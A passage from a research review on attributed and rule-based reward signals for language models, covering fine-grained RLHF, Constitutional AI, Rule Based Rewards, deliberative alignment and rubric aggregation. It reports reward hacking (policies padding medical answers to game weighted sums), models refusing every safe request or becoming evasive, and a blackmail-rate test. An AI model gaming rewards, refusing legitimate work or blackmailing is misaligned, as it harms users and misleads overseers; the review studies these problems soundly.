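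Suppose a sentence without commas is relevant but false. At its last token, the policy gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, leaving aside the drift term. If the next sentence is relevant and true, the policy gets 0.8 at the end of it, plus the completeness reward if the answer ends there. A preference reward model would instead give one number at the end of the answer.

The policy still doesn't receive the category names, because verdicts at the same token merge into one weighted sum. The update uses only that sum and the token's location.

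The workers evaluated the resulting models on 200 test questions. They found fewer errors of both marked types in the fine-grained model's answers than in the preference-trained model's. Compared with the starting model, the preference-trained model gave answers with fewer factual errors but more irrelevance and repetition. On completeness, the fine-grained model won 19.5% of comparisons with the preference-trained one, lost 9.5% and tied 71%.

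The overall verdict was closer, with 30.5% wins, 24.5% losses and 45% ties. If that comparison also covered the 200 questions, it comes to 61 wins against 49, and a gap at least that wide would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. The completeness result, 39 wins to 19, is less likely to be due to chance. Still, the preference model had trained on this kind of overall judgement and the other model had not, so even a draw would be a respectable result for the other model.

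Automatic scores show the same pattern. The factuality reward model passed 81.6% of sentences after fine-grained training, 78.1% after preference training and 74.9% before either kind of training. For relevance, the figures were 51.3%, 48.2% and 51.3%. These scores are biased towards the fine-grained policy, though, because it was trained against the same reward models.

Wu and colleagues also removed one reward model at a time and retrained the policy. The table gives the results on the development questions.

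| Reward models in training | Sub-sentences passed for relevance | Sentences passed for facts | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| Without facts | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

Removing any one of the three rewards hurt performance in the category it covered, so all three were having an effect. Without the relevance reward, the policy copied large chunks of the passages, which made its answers very complete and very long. Without the factuality reward, it answered the question directly, ignored the passages and made things up. The other scores also changed, since criteria in a weighted sum trade off against each other.

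The completeness reward model picked the right answer in 70.9% of pairs and the holistic preference model in 57.2%, where guessing would get 50%. Wu and colleagues take this as support for the idea that overall quality is more ambiguous than a specific kind of error. That may be true, but the figures are easy to misread because the two models were given different tests.

A program chose the better answer in each completeness pair. Workers had written a corrected version of each answer, and the program matched that version to sentences in the source passages. It then scored new answers by how well they covered the same sentences, which produced 6,821 training pairs. The preference model trained on 14,981 pairs that people had judged, with ties removed. So 70.9% measures how well a model can reproduce the output of a fairly consistent formula, while 57.2% measures how well a model can reproduce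 human choices, including any noise in them. A fair comparison would need people to judge the same pairs twice, once for completeness and once overall.

### Location and category in the same experiment

Wu and colleagues ran a second task, detoxification, in which the holistic and fine-grained versions differed only in where the reward was applied. They trained GPT-2 to continue web text without becoming toxic, using Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer trained on human labels. The holistic version scored the finished text. The fine-grained version scored the text after each sentence, rewarding the sentence if toxicity had fallen and penalising it if toxicity had risen.

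If p is the toxicity score, the rewards for the L sentences add up to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{L}\big[p(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - p(y_1,\dots,y_j)\big] = p(\text{empty text}) - p(y_1,\dots,y_L)$$

because every intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Apart from a constant, this is the same total as the holistic reward. The two versions measured the same thing and differed in when they delivered it.

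Sentence-level training reduced toxicity much more than holistic training did. Wu and colleagues scored the most toxic of four continuations for each prompt, and the scores averaged 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 after holistic training and 0.081 after sentence-level training. Sentence-level training also reduced fluency less. These results fit Jia and colleagues' suggestion that step rewards make up for the limits of current algorithms.

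However, the holistic version needed a drift penalty three times as strong to keep the text fluent, and a stronger penalty generally left more toxicity.

The detoxification task has only one kind of error, so it can't test whether naming the type of error helps. The question-answering task can't isolate that effect either, because the category and the location changed together. The underlying labels also changed, from comparisons between answers to marked-up errors and corrections. Two further versions would have helped separate these effects. One would add up the three category scores and give the total at the end of the answer, and the other would mark faulty sentences without distinguishing the type of fault.

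### Newer tests with a preference control

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) used detailed labels to produce better training examples instead of a more detailed reward. Annotators read two answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, and ticked reasons such as "It repeats itself unnecessarily". The same model then rewrote its answer one disliked passage at a time, with the reasons in its prompt. Each version and the next formed a preference pair, so 277 answers yielded 1,303 pairs.

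Four people compared the trained models' answers to 40 new prompts. The model trained on step-by-step edits had an Elo score of 1634, compared with 1465 for the model trained on ordinary A/B preferences. This 169-point gap corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons, though its 95% interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points. The number of pairs explains little of the difference, since a model trained on just 277 of the edited pairs still scored 1620.

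It's less clear that the reasons explain the result. In an ordinary preference pair, both answers are samples from the same model, and the winner may be only slightly better than the loser. In an edited pair, the winner is a deliberate correction of the loser. The method therefore combines reasons, locations and corrections, and the experiment doesn't vary them separately. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest a test in which annotators skip the reasons and the model has to guess what was wrong with each passage. They also leave open whether the method would improve frontier models.

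A small robotics experiment comes closer to testing reasons on their own. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons between simulated drives across rough ground. For each pair, a person chose the better drive and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reasons applied to the whole drive, so they identified a criterion but not a point in the drive.

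The reward model had two outputs, one predicting the choice and one predicting the reasons. Both used the same hidden layer, so learning to predict reasons could change how the model scored a drive. The policy received only the score. Nayak and colleagues trained one version on preferences alone and another with the reasons added. They also tried a simple penalty on reward scores that were very large or varied widely from step to step. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without a collision, and how often three annotators chose its drives in blind comparisons. Each cell gives results for two weights on the learned reward, 0.1 and 0.2.

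| Reward model trained on | Successful drives | Chosen in blind comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 66.7%, 65.0% | 33.1%, 23.1% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73.3%, 68.3% | 65.4%, 66.6% |
| Preferences and the penalty | 75.0%, 81.7% | 68.3%, 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3%, 73.3% | 67.2%, 80.0% |

The reasons improved results over preferences alone, by a lot in the blind comparisons and modestly in the success rate. But the penalty, which contains no information about the reasons, did at least as well on both measures. Perhaps the reasons mostly stabilized a reward model trained on very little data, and any extra training task would have done the same. Shuffling the reasons between drives would have tested this.

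In image generation, *Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) also reports only a small gain from separating attributes. Training on separate attributes instead of binary preferences reduced the count of negative attributes from 5.27 to 5.18. Training on a single scalar score did clearly worse than either, at 5.84. Scalar scores and binary preferences are both holistic signals, and the difference between them was several times larger than the gain from separating attributes.

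### What detailed labels cost and how far people agree

Detailed labels take little extra time. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, workers spent about 6 minutes per question whether they marked up and corrected one answer or made six comparisons among four answers. Annotators timed by CH-Wang and colleagues took 455 seconds per pair for the full procedure and 419 for a plain preference, a difference of 9%. Most of the work seems to be reading the answers carefully, which a preference also requires.

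The reliability of these labels is more mixed. In the study by Wu and colleagues, two workers agreed on relevance for 83% of sub-sentences, on facts for 92% of sentences and on completeness for 85% of answers. They agreed less on overall comparisons. Because they rarely chose exactly the same boundaries for an error, the reward models score whole sub-sentences and sentences.

Raw percentages also overstate the labellers' reliability. Workers called 75% of answers incomplete, and two people labelling at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. Corrected for chance, 85% agreement becomes about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

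CH-Wang and colleagues found the reverse pattern. Agreement on overall preferences was 0.47, while agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. Their annotators chose from 39 possible reasons for liking or disliking a passage and were not told to mark every fault, so two people could each mark a real problem and leave the other's unmarked. Unmarked problems do little harm when a model only repairs what someone has marked, but they would do more harm to a reward model that treated every unmarked passage as free of errors.

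Overall preferences can look very reliable if a developer discards conflicting labels. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA had three to five people rate each of more than 40,000 response pairs and explain their choice in a sentence or two. They kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped pairs on which even those differed widely. Agreement in the remaining data was 0.89, partly because of this filtering.

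Naming an attribute also doesn't guarantee that annotators will agree on it. *Poolwise* (2026) measured how well one annotator's ratings matched the others' in an earlier NVIDIA dataset, HelpSteer2. Reliability was 0.63 for correctness and 0.62 for helpfulness, a very broad attribute, but only 0.26 for coherence. This may be because most of the answers were coherent, which would leave little real variation for raters to agree about.

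The categories need to fit the task. The museum answer with two Roman objects could pass all three checks used by Wu and colleagues, since it is relevant and could be factually correct and complete. CH-Wang and colleagues offer the reason "It ignores the instructions I gave", which would cover the fault but not identify which instruction was ignored. They built their list of reasons from a pilot study of answers based on a source document, and expect that tutoring, therapy or code would need a new list.

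The order of the checks can also distort the results. Wu and colleagues told workers to check for irrelevance first and not to check irrelevant passages for factual errors. Irrelevance and repetition made up 76% of the marked errors, and factual errors made up 24%. A developer who read those figures as the model's true error rates would underestimate how often it gets facts wrong.

Language models can do some of this labelling. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had models mark translation errors, propaganda techniques and faults in text generated from data. The models agreed only moderately with skilled human annotators, but made mistakes at about the same rate as skilled crowdworkers and cost much less.

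## Critiques and graders that cite written rules

Human labels are slow to collect, and they go out of date when a developer changes a rule. Since 2022, developers have also had language models judge answers against the written rules. A language model can state which rule an answer broke and why, so it can produce attributed signals in bulk. But the model in training benefits from the stated reason only if the developer keeps that reason in the training data, and the best-known method leaves it out.

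### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe how they trained a harmless assistant at Anthropic without any human labels for harm. Instead they used a "constitution" of 16 short principles, many of them similar. (The labels for helpfulness still came from people.) The first stage starts from a model that has learned only to be helpful, and so often complies with harmful requests:

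1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful behaviour, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. A program draws one principle at random and asks the model to criticise its own answer. In the wifi example, the instruction is to identify ways in which the answer is harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. The model replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
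3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the problem.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, with a new random principle each time, until there are four revisions.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the prompts and revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

The critique in step 2 is an attributed signal. It can be more specific than the principle. In the wifi example, the critique mentions privacy, which the instruction doesn't. But step 5 leaves out both the critique and the faulty original. The new model sees only a prompt and an acceptable answer, so it receives no failure signal.

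The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model generates two answers to each of 182,831 harmful prompts. A separate feedback model receives both answers and one randomly drawn principle, and chooses the better answer. The researchers record the probability it gives to each option, say 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and train a preference model (their term for a reward model) to match these probabilities. The rest of the training follows standard RLHF.

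The rule is missing from the signal at this step, just as an annotator's reason is missing from ordinary preference data. The preference model learns from the prompt, the answers and the probabilities, but not from the principle used to produce those probabilities. Since many of the 16 principles overlap, less information may be lost than if they were all distinct.

In one version, the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing. This improved its accuracy on 438 test comparisons, but also pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues found that training worked better when they restricted these probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, so the written reasoning was reduced to a single number in that range.

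Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistants more harmless than assistants trained on human labels. With too much training, however, the policy began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative prompts. The policy itself received only a score, but the principles were written down, so the researchers could rewrite some of them to discourage overreaction. After they did, the answers seemed to improve.

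### Whether the critique helps

Bai and colleagues also tried skipping the critique and asking for a revision directly. A preference model trained on human judgements of harmlessness scored both kinds of revision. Critiques improved small models' revisions but made no noticeable difference for large models. The researchers read critiques from their 52-billion-parameter model and found some reasonable, but many inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. They kept the critique step partly because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

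The revision request in the wifi example already lists the kinds of content to remove, so a model that skips the critique can still read the criteria. The experiment therefore measures what a written critique adds when the model already knows roughly what to look for, and it doesn't show that naming the violated rule is unimportant. A large model may not need a critique to fix a blatantly harmful answer, but a critique might help more with the museum answer, where the repeated culture is less obvious.

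The number of principles had little effect on harmlessness scores either. Bai and colleagues expected a longer list to make the revisions more varied, which would help during reinforcement learning, but they didn't measure this.

### One broad principle or many specific ones

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to testing whether naming the rule matters. The researchers studied five traits that a model might express in conversation: desire for power, desire for self-preservation, desire for self-replication, a tendency to take risks, and insistence on its own identity. They generated questions about each trait and had a model write two answers to each question.

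The researchers then used a feedback model to label the same pairs of answers twice. The first time, they gave it one of four principles about the trait that the question targeted. The second time, they gave it one of nine principles about the good of humanity, such as which answer poses less of a threat to humanity. They trained a preference model with 175 billion parameters on each set of labels, and the principles were the only difference between the two.

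On nine test sets about these and closely related traits, the specific principles did slightly better on average. The general principles did almost as well for some traits, but on self-identity they led to the harmless choice only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity.

The order reversed on more conventional harms, where the general principles worked better in 500 comparisons on which four crowdworkers had agreed about the less harmful answer. Something similar had happened with Sparrow, when human testers attacking a general rule exposed harms missing from the list of specific rules. A named rule helps a labeller find violations of that rule but can draw attention away from other harms.

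Both kinds of preference model improved sharply between 52 and 175 billion parameters, and the general principles seemed to work only at the larger size.

In this experiment, only the feedback model received the name of the rule. The preference model learned from a probability in both cases, so the results concern attribution during measurement. The researchers also matched the specific principles to the questions, which gave those principles an advantage besides their wording. A question about power, for example, came with a principle about power, so the feedback model had a directly relevant criterion. Drawing at random from all the specific principles might have worked less well.

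Kundu and colleagues then trained policies with the general principles. When they added human helpfulness labels, the policy was nearly as harmless as one trained with the original constitution, and it expressed less desire for power and survival. Without those labels, the policy became evasive after about 250 steps. An automatic harmfulness score could not detect that its answers had become useless, and rated it the least harmful of all. Crowdworkers instructed to penalise evasion marked it down.

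A broad principle also leaves its interpretation to the model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that a model will interpret "good for humanity" according to its training data, and that developers may not notice the resulting bias before deployment. Specific principles leave less room for interpretation, but the trained model may still not follow them. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained with Constitutional AI follows a specific principle in its constitution.

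### A safety policy as a list of propositions

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) that an instruction like "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves too much for the feedback model to decide. They wanted to enforce a detailed policy on which requests to refuse and how. Under this policy, the model should comply with some requests, refuse others briefly, and decline a third group with more care, for example when a user mentions self-harm.

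They broke each desired response into propositions, which are yes/no statements about an answer. For a brief refusal, these include "contains a short apology", "states an inability to comply" and "contains judgmental language". A grader, here a language model, reads the answer and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The method also combines the propositions into probabilities for five overall classes, ranging from an ideal answer to one with disallowed content. The reward for an answer c to a prompt p is

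$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\varphi_i(p,c)$$

where R_rm is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is one of the grader's probabilities, and each w is a weight.

To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. A prompt that called for refusal might get one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the forbidden content. The policy implies a ranking, and the fitting procedure penalises any pair in which the better answer leads by less than one point:

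$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\big)$$

If the perfect refusal scores 2.0 and a judgmental one scores 1.6, the penalty is 0.4. Fitting can reduce this penalty by lowering the weight on judgmental language. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights. The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand and used them to tune the grader's instructions.

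The table shows how people who knew the policy well rated the trained models. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Safety training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The 5.4-point lead over human labels is well outside the margin of error. The 1.3-point lead over the model with no safety training could be noise, since each score has a standard error of 0.7 or 0.8. However, only 70 of the 353 prompts in this evaluation called for a brief refusal. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, 96.0% of the rule-trained model's answers were free of disallowed content, compared with 69.3% without safety training and 99.8% with human safety labels. These figures come from the grader's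 own propositions, but two other automatic tools ranked the models in the same order.

The first model trained on the human labels refused every safe request in the test set. Annotators had sampled four answers per request from a model and rated them, but their instructions didn't specify how often to include an unnecessary refusal as a bad example. Only a third of the safe requests had one, so good refusals outnumbered bad ones by three to one. The safety data made up 1% of the reward model's training set, but that was enough to teach it that refusing was nearly as good as helping. The researchers added refusals by hand and trained the model again. The table shows the corrected version.

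In this case, the annotators had the rule in writing, but the reward model had to infer it from their ratings, and the rule was lost. A grader that checks directly for refusals of safe requests doesn't depend on a dataset containing the right examples.

The comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from naming each proposition, because the method also replaced human labellers with a model and bypassed the training of a reward model on safety preferences. Mu and colleagues observed that language models judge specific propositions more accurately than a whole policy at once. A more direct test would have the same grader judge both ways, then train a separate model on each set of verdicts.

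The approach also needs a capable grader. Across four model sizes, average accuracy on the hand-labelled propositions was 44%, 68%, 75% and 94%, where chance is 50%. Policies trained with weaker graders refused more safe requests. The reward for a brief refusal uses 15 propositions and the five class probabilities. If errors were independent, even the largest grader, whose unrounded accuracy is 93.6%, would get all 15 propositions right for only about 37% of answers.

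One wrong verdict has a limited effect on a weighted sum, so these mistakes can affect the reward less than they affect a developer who relies on any individual verdict. Because each verdict names its proposition, the developer can rewrite the instructions for a faulty proposition and correct every later verdict on it, whereas correcting human labels may mean collecting them again. The policy, like Sparrow, receives only the total.

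### Training a model on the text of the policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that puts the rules into the model's training text. Developers start with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. They add the relevant part of the safety policy to its instructions, collect its reasoning and answers, and keep those that a reward model with access to the policy rates highly. They then delete the policy from the instructions and fine-tune the model on the kept examples. Because the policy is no longer in the prompt, the model has to learn its contents to reproduce the reasoning. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

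OpenAI contrasts this with Constitutional AI, which uses only the labels in training, so knowledge of the rules is "lost to the model". In one example, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution cipher to ask for a payment method that the police can't trace, for use on a pornography site. In its reasoning, OpenAI's o1 model decodes the message, checks it against the policy, and classifies it as a request to facilitate wrongdoing. It then refuses.

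Deliberative alignment thus teaches a model the names of rules, but mostly through examples of good reasoning. When the model gives a bad answer during reinforcement learning, the feedback is still a score. The model has to infer which rule it broke, which is easier for a model trained on the rules than for one that wasn't.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted attempts to get around its safety training better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did, and also refused fewer harmless requests. These models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of citing the policy. A cleaner test would train the same model on the same answers with references to the policy removed from its reasoning. It is also less clear how well the method works in open models with weaker reasoning, a question Jin, Wu and colleagues study in *Reasoning over Precedents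 Alongside Statutes*.

In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the method teaches a model to avoid breaking rules as written rather than to share the aims behind them. Mowshowitz considers it useful for a well-intentioned model that makes mistakes within a fixed set of rules, but dangerous as the main strategy for a more capable one. A reader commenting on the post raises a more practical objection, that rules of the form "don't do X" give a model no guidance when an action has a small chance of causing X or when every available option breaks some rule.

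### Rules and reasons in current constitutions

Anthropic has since moved from short principles towards explanation. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules. Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to understand its situation well enough to work out for itself any rule the company might write. Some absolute prohibitions remain, and Anthropic tries to explain those too. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, that models "need to understand why we want them to behave in certain ways". The company argues that a model that understands a rule's purpose may apply it sensibly to a case the rule's author didn't foresee.

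*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic also uses the constitution to generate synthetic training data and rank responses. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* also lists data that helps Claude learn the constitution itself, and conversations where the document might be relevant. Text about the constitution can teach the model the reasons directly, while a ranking can't unless the developer also trains on the explanation for it.

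On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports that training on demonstrations of good behaviour is often not enough. Its best results came from teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others, or from richer descriptions of Claude's overall character. Clauday's news digest *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* gives figures for a test in which a model has an opportunity to commit blackmail. Training on responses that included ethical deliberation reportedly cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 3%, while training on the same responses without the deliberation cut it only to 15%.

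If those figures are right, they are good evidence for including reasons in training examples, but weaker evidence for attributed failure signals, because the deliberation explains a good response rather than diagnosing a bad one.

OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is its Model Spec. In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's Jason Wolfe, who welcomes Anthropic's document and says the two may differ on some key points.

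### How a critique gets the reason wrong

*Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the mistakes in critiques into six types. Four language models criticised the same answers, and each criticism gave the location of a flaw, a description, the criterion it violates, its severity and a suggested revision. GPT-4 then compared the criticisms and marked each one as correct or as containing one of the six errors. Human annotators had given each type of error a weight from 1 to 5.

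A correct criticism of the museum answer would point out that the dodecahedron and the Lycurgus Cup are both Roman, cite requirement 2, and suggest an object from another culture. The table shows the six errors applied to that answer.

| Error | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No such flaw | 5 | "The entry on the Phaistos Disc doesn't discuss its origins", when it does |
| Wrong description | 4 | "The dodecahedron and the cup are both Greek" |
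| Wrong suggestion | 4 | "Replace the cup with the Portland Vase", which is also Roman |
| Wrong criterion | 2 | The repeated culture, listed under requirement 1 (exactly five artefacts) |
| Wrong severity | 1 | The repeated culture, marked as negligible |
| Unhelpful suggestion | 1 | "Mention that both objects are Roman" |

The low weight for a wrong criterion makes sense if the recipient reads the whole criticism. A model that learns that both objects are Roman and that one should be removed can fix the answer even if the criticism cites requirement 1. The mistake is much more serious for a developer who only tallies failures by criterion, because they would see a counting problem and might spend time fixing the wrong thing.

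Lan and colleagues used the weights to train a model to write better critiques. They added up the weights of the errors in each critique, then paired critiques whose totals differed by more than 5, treating the one with the lower total as better. One invented flaw wouldn't put a critique more than 5 above an error-free one, but an invented flaw and a wrong severity would. A critique isn't penalized for overlooking a real flaw, because the total covers only the criticisms it makes.

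A second check partly addresses this and also catches some of GPT-4's own mistakes. Four small models each revised the original answer eight times using each critique, and the researchers kept a pair only if the supposedly better critique led to better revisions on average. Reinforcement learning lowered critique quality from 5.71 to 4.84 on a ten-point scale without this check, but raised it to 6.07 with the check.

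Lan and colleagues also tested leaving the written criteria out of the training data. The quality of the critiques fell from 5.71 to 5.46, but GPT-4's rating of the revisions based on them rose from 5.78 to 6.17. On maths and coding problems, where revised answers could be checked objectively, the success rate fell from 19.3% to 19.1%. The researchers don't know why the ratings diverged. Perhaps a model with a list of criteria writes a more complete critique, and some of the extra points distract the model revising the answer.

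## Sums, vetoes and reward hacking

Developers usually combine a rubric's verdicts into one reward with a weighted sum. Recent experiments suggest that how the verdicts are combined can matter as much as the criteria, because it determines whether a policy can offset a serious failure with easy successes elsewhere.

### Three rules for combining verdicts

Let s be 1 if an answer complies with a criterion and 0 if it doesn't. (An answer complies with a prohibition by avoiding the forbidden thing.) If w is the weight of each criterion, the weighted sum is

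$$R_{\text{sum}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A veto multiplies this reward by the verdicts on a set H of hard constraints, so one violation cancels it:

$$R_{\text{veto}} = R_{\text{sum}} \prod_{i\in H} s_i$$

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use this rule to penalise known hacks.

Conjunctive groups are a compromise. The developer divides the rubric into groups, and group k earns its combined weight W only if the answer complies with every criterion in it:

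$$R_{\text{group}} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i\in I_k} s_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

The museum answer with two Roman objects scores 0.75 under the sum and 0 under a veto. It scores 0.5 if requirements 1 and 2 (the choice of objects) form one group and requirements 3 and 4 (the text about them) form another. All three rules give the whole answer one reward. Distributing each criterion's credit over the relevant tokens is a separate problem.

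When scores are summed, an answer can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. Suppose the museum rubric has six more requirements that are easy to meet, such as a heading for each object, and all ten count equally. An answer that fails only requirement 2, because two of its objects are Roman, scores 0.9. An answer with objects from five different cultures that misses two of the easy requirements scores 0.8. GRPO would favour the first answer, but a veto on requirement 2 would reverse the order.

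Conjunctive groups limit compensation less drastically. If the policy complies with criterion i with probability p, independently of the other criteria, then raising that probability increases the expected reward at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{group}}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j\in I_k,\; j\neq i} p_j$$

In a group of four equal criteria that carries half the total weight, the rate for one criterion is 0.5 × 0.2³, or 0.004, if the policy meets each of the other three 20% of the time. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the rate is about 0.36. Under a sum, the rate would be 0.125 in both cases. Meeting an easy criterion therefore adds almost nothing to the reward in a group that the policy usually fails.

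### What a veto costs

The same multiplication can leave the policy with nothing to learn from. Suppose four independent criteria are all vetoes and a policy meets each one half the time. An answer then passes all four one time in 16. If GRPO samples eight answers per prompt, the chance that none passes is (15/16)⁸, or about 60%. Every reward in such a group is zero, so every advantage is zero too.

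| Rule for the four criteria | Groups of eight with identical rewards |
|---|---|
| Sum | 0.04% |
| Sum, with a veto on one criterion | 0.4% |
| Two conjunctive groups of two | 1% |
| Veto on all four | 60% |

A veto on one criterion removes little training signal here because the policy meets that criterion half the time. If the policy met it only 1% of the time, 92% of groups would contain only zeros, and progress on the other criteria would earn no reward in those groups. A veto is therefore best suited to violations that the policy already avoids fairly often.

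Real criteria aren't independent, but the problem also appears in practice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged an entire medical rubric into one pass-or-fail description, and in 63% to 66% of its groups of eight answers, all eight received the same reward.

### Higher scores and worse medical answers

The same researchers tested how compensation affects medical advice. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for 300 steps on medical questions with roughly 30 criteria each. They then evaluated it with two scores on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria from physicians. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, much like the rubrics used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria, absent from training, that physicians had agreed on. An answer meets these by getting the main decision right for the user, for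 example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

Training on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. It fell in all three training runs, and an 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained 4B model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

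The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced both scores. Its agreement with physicians' verdicts was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, though it did worse on complex answers. Judges with no rubric also preferred the untrained model. When ties and inconsistent verdicts are excluded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 66% of blind comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 94%.

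The incentive was measurable before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored the edited versions. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase. When the same criteria were in conjunctive groups, naming an item no longer raised the reward.

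The table shows what happened when the researchers changed the reward and retrained the 4B model.

| Reward in training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria in conjunctive groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
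| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 | 9,600 |

Regrouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Having the judge read the whole list and give one score from 1 to 10 recovered nearly 40%. Making answers shorter recovered almost nothing. Changing the weights didn't help either. Appropriateness was 25.3 when critical criteria had triple weight and formatting and duplicate criteria had none. Missing a heavier criterion loses more points, but the policy can still make them up on other criteria.

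ProRubric, the method the paper proposes, sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description. Every description ends with a failure clause naming something that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric sorted 32 criteria into four groups: recognising an emergency, explaining possible causes, describing the expected tests, and communicating clearly.

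These results favour coarser verdicts in medicine. None of the better versions rewards a criterion on its own. A strict pass or fail for each group seems less important, since a version of ProRubric with four levels of credit per group scored 36.3. The experiment is evidence against rewarding criteria separately, but it doesn't test whether a judge should have named criteria at all, because even the judge that gave one overall score read every named criterion first.

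Even ProRubric ended 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. Its reward is still a sum over groups, so a policy can raise its reward by adding material that satisfies another group. The researchers regard the drop as a trade-off, because the untrained model's cautious answers missed most of the specific requirements. A moderate penalty for drifting from the starting model improved the trade-off considerably. At a penalty coefficient of 0.01, ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the weighted sum scored 27.9 and 27.7.

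The method with the highest appropriateness score used no reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned the model on a public set of answers, each the best of six samples according to a rubric. This raised appropriateness to 66.3, with coverage about level with ProRubric's. So the same kind of rubric can be useful for choosing examples even when it is a poor target for optimisation. But the fine-tuned 8B model lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while ProRubric and the weighted sum each gained about 7.

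### Where the pattern differs

The researchers also trained separate models for science, dialogue and writing. They compared these domains with medicine on four general criteria: answering the main request first, adapting to the user's situation, leaving out unhelpful or repeated material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows the change from the untrained model, averaged over three runs.

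| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

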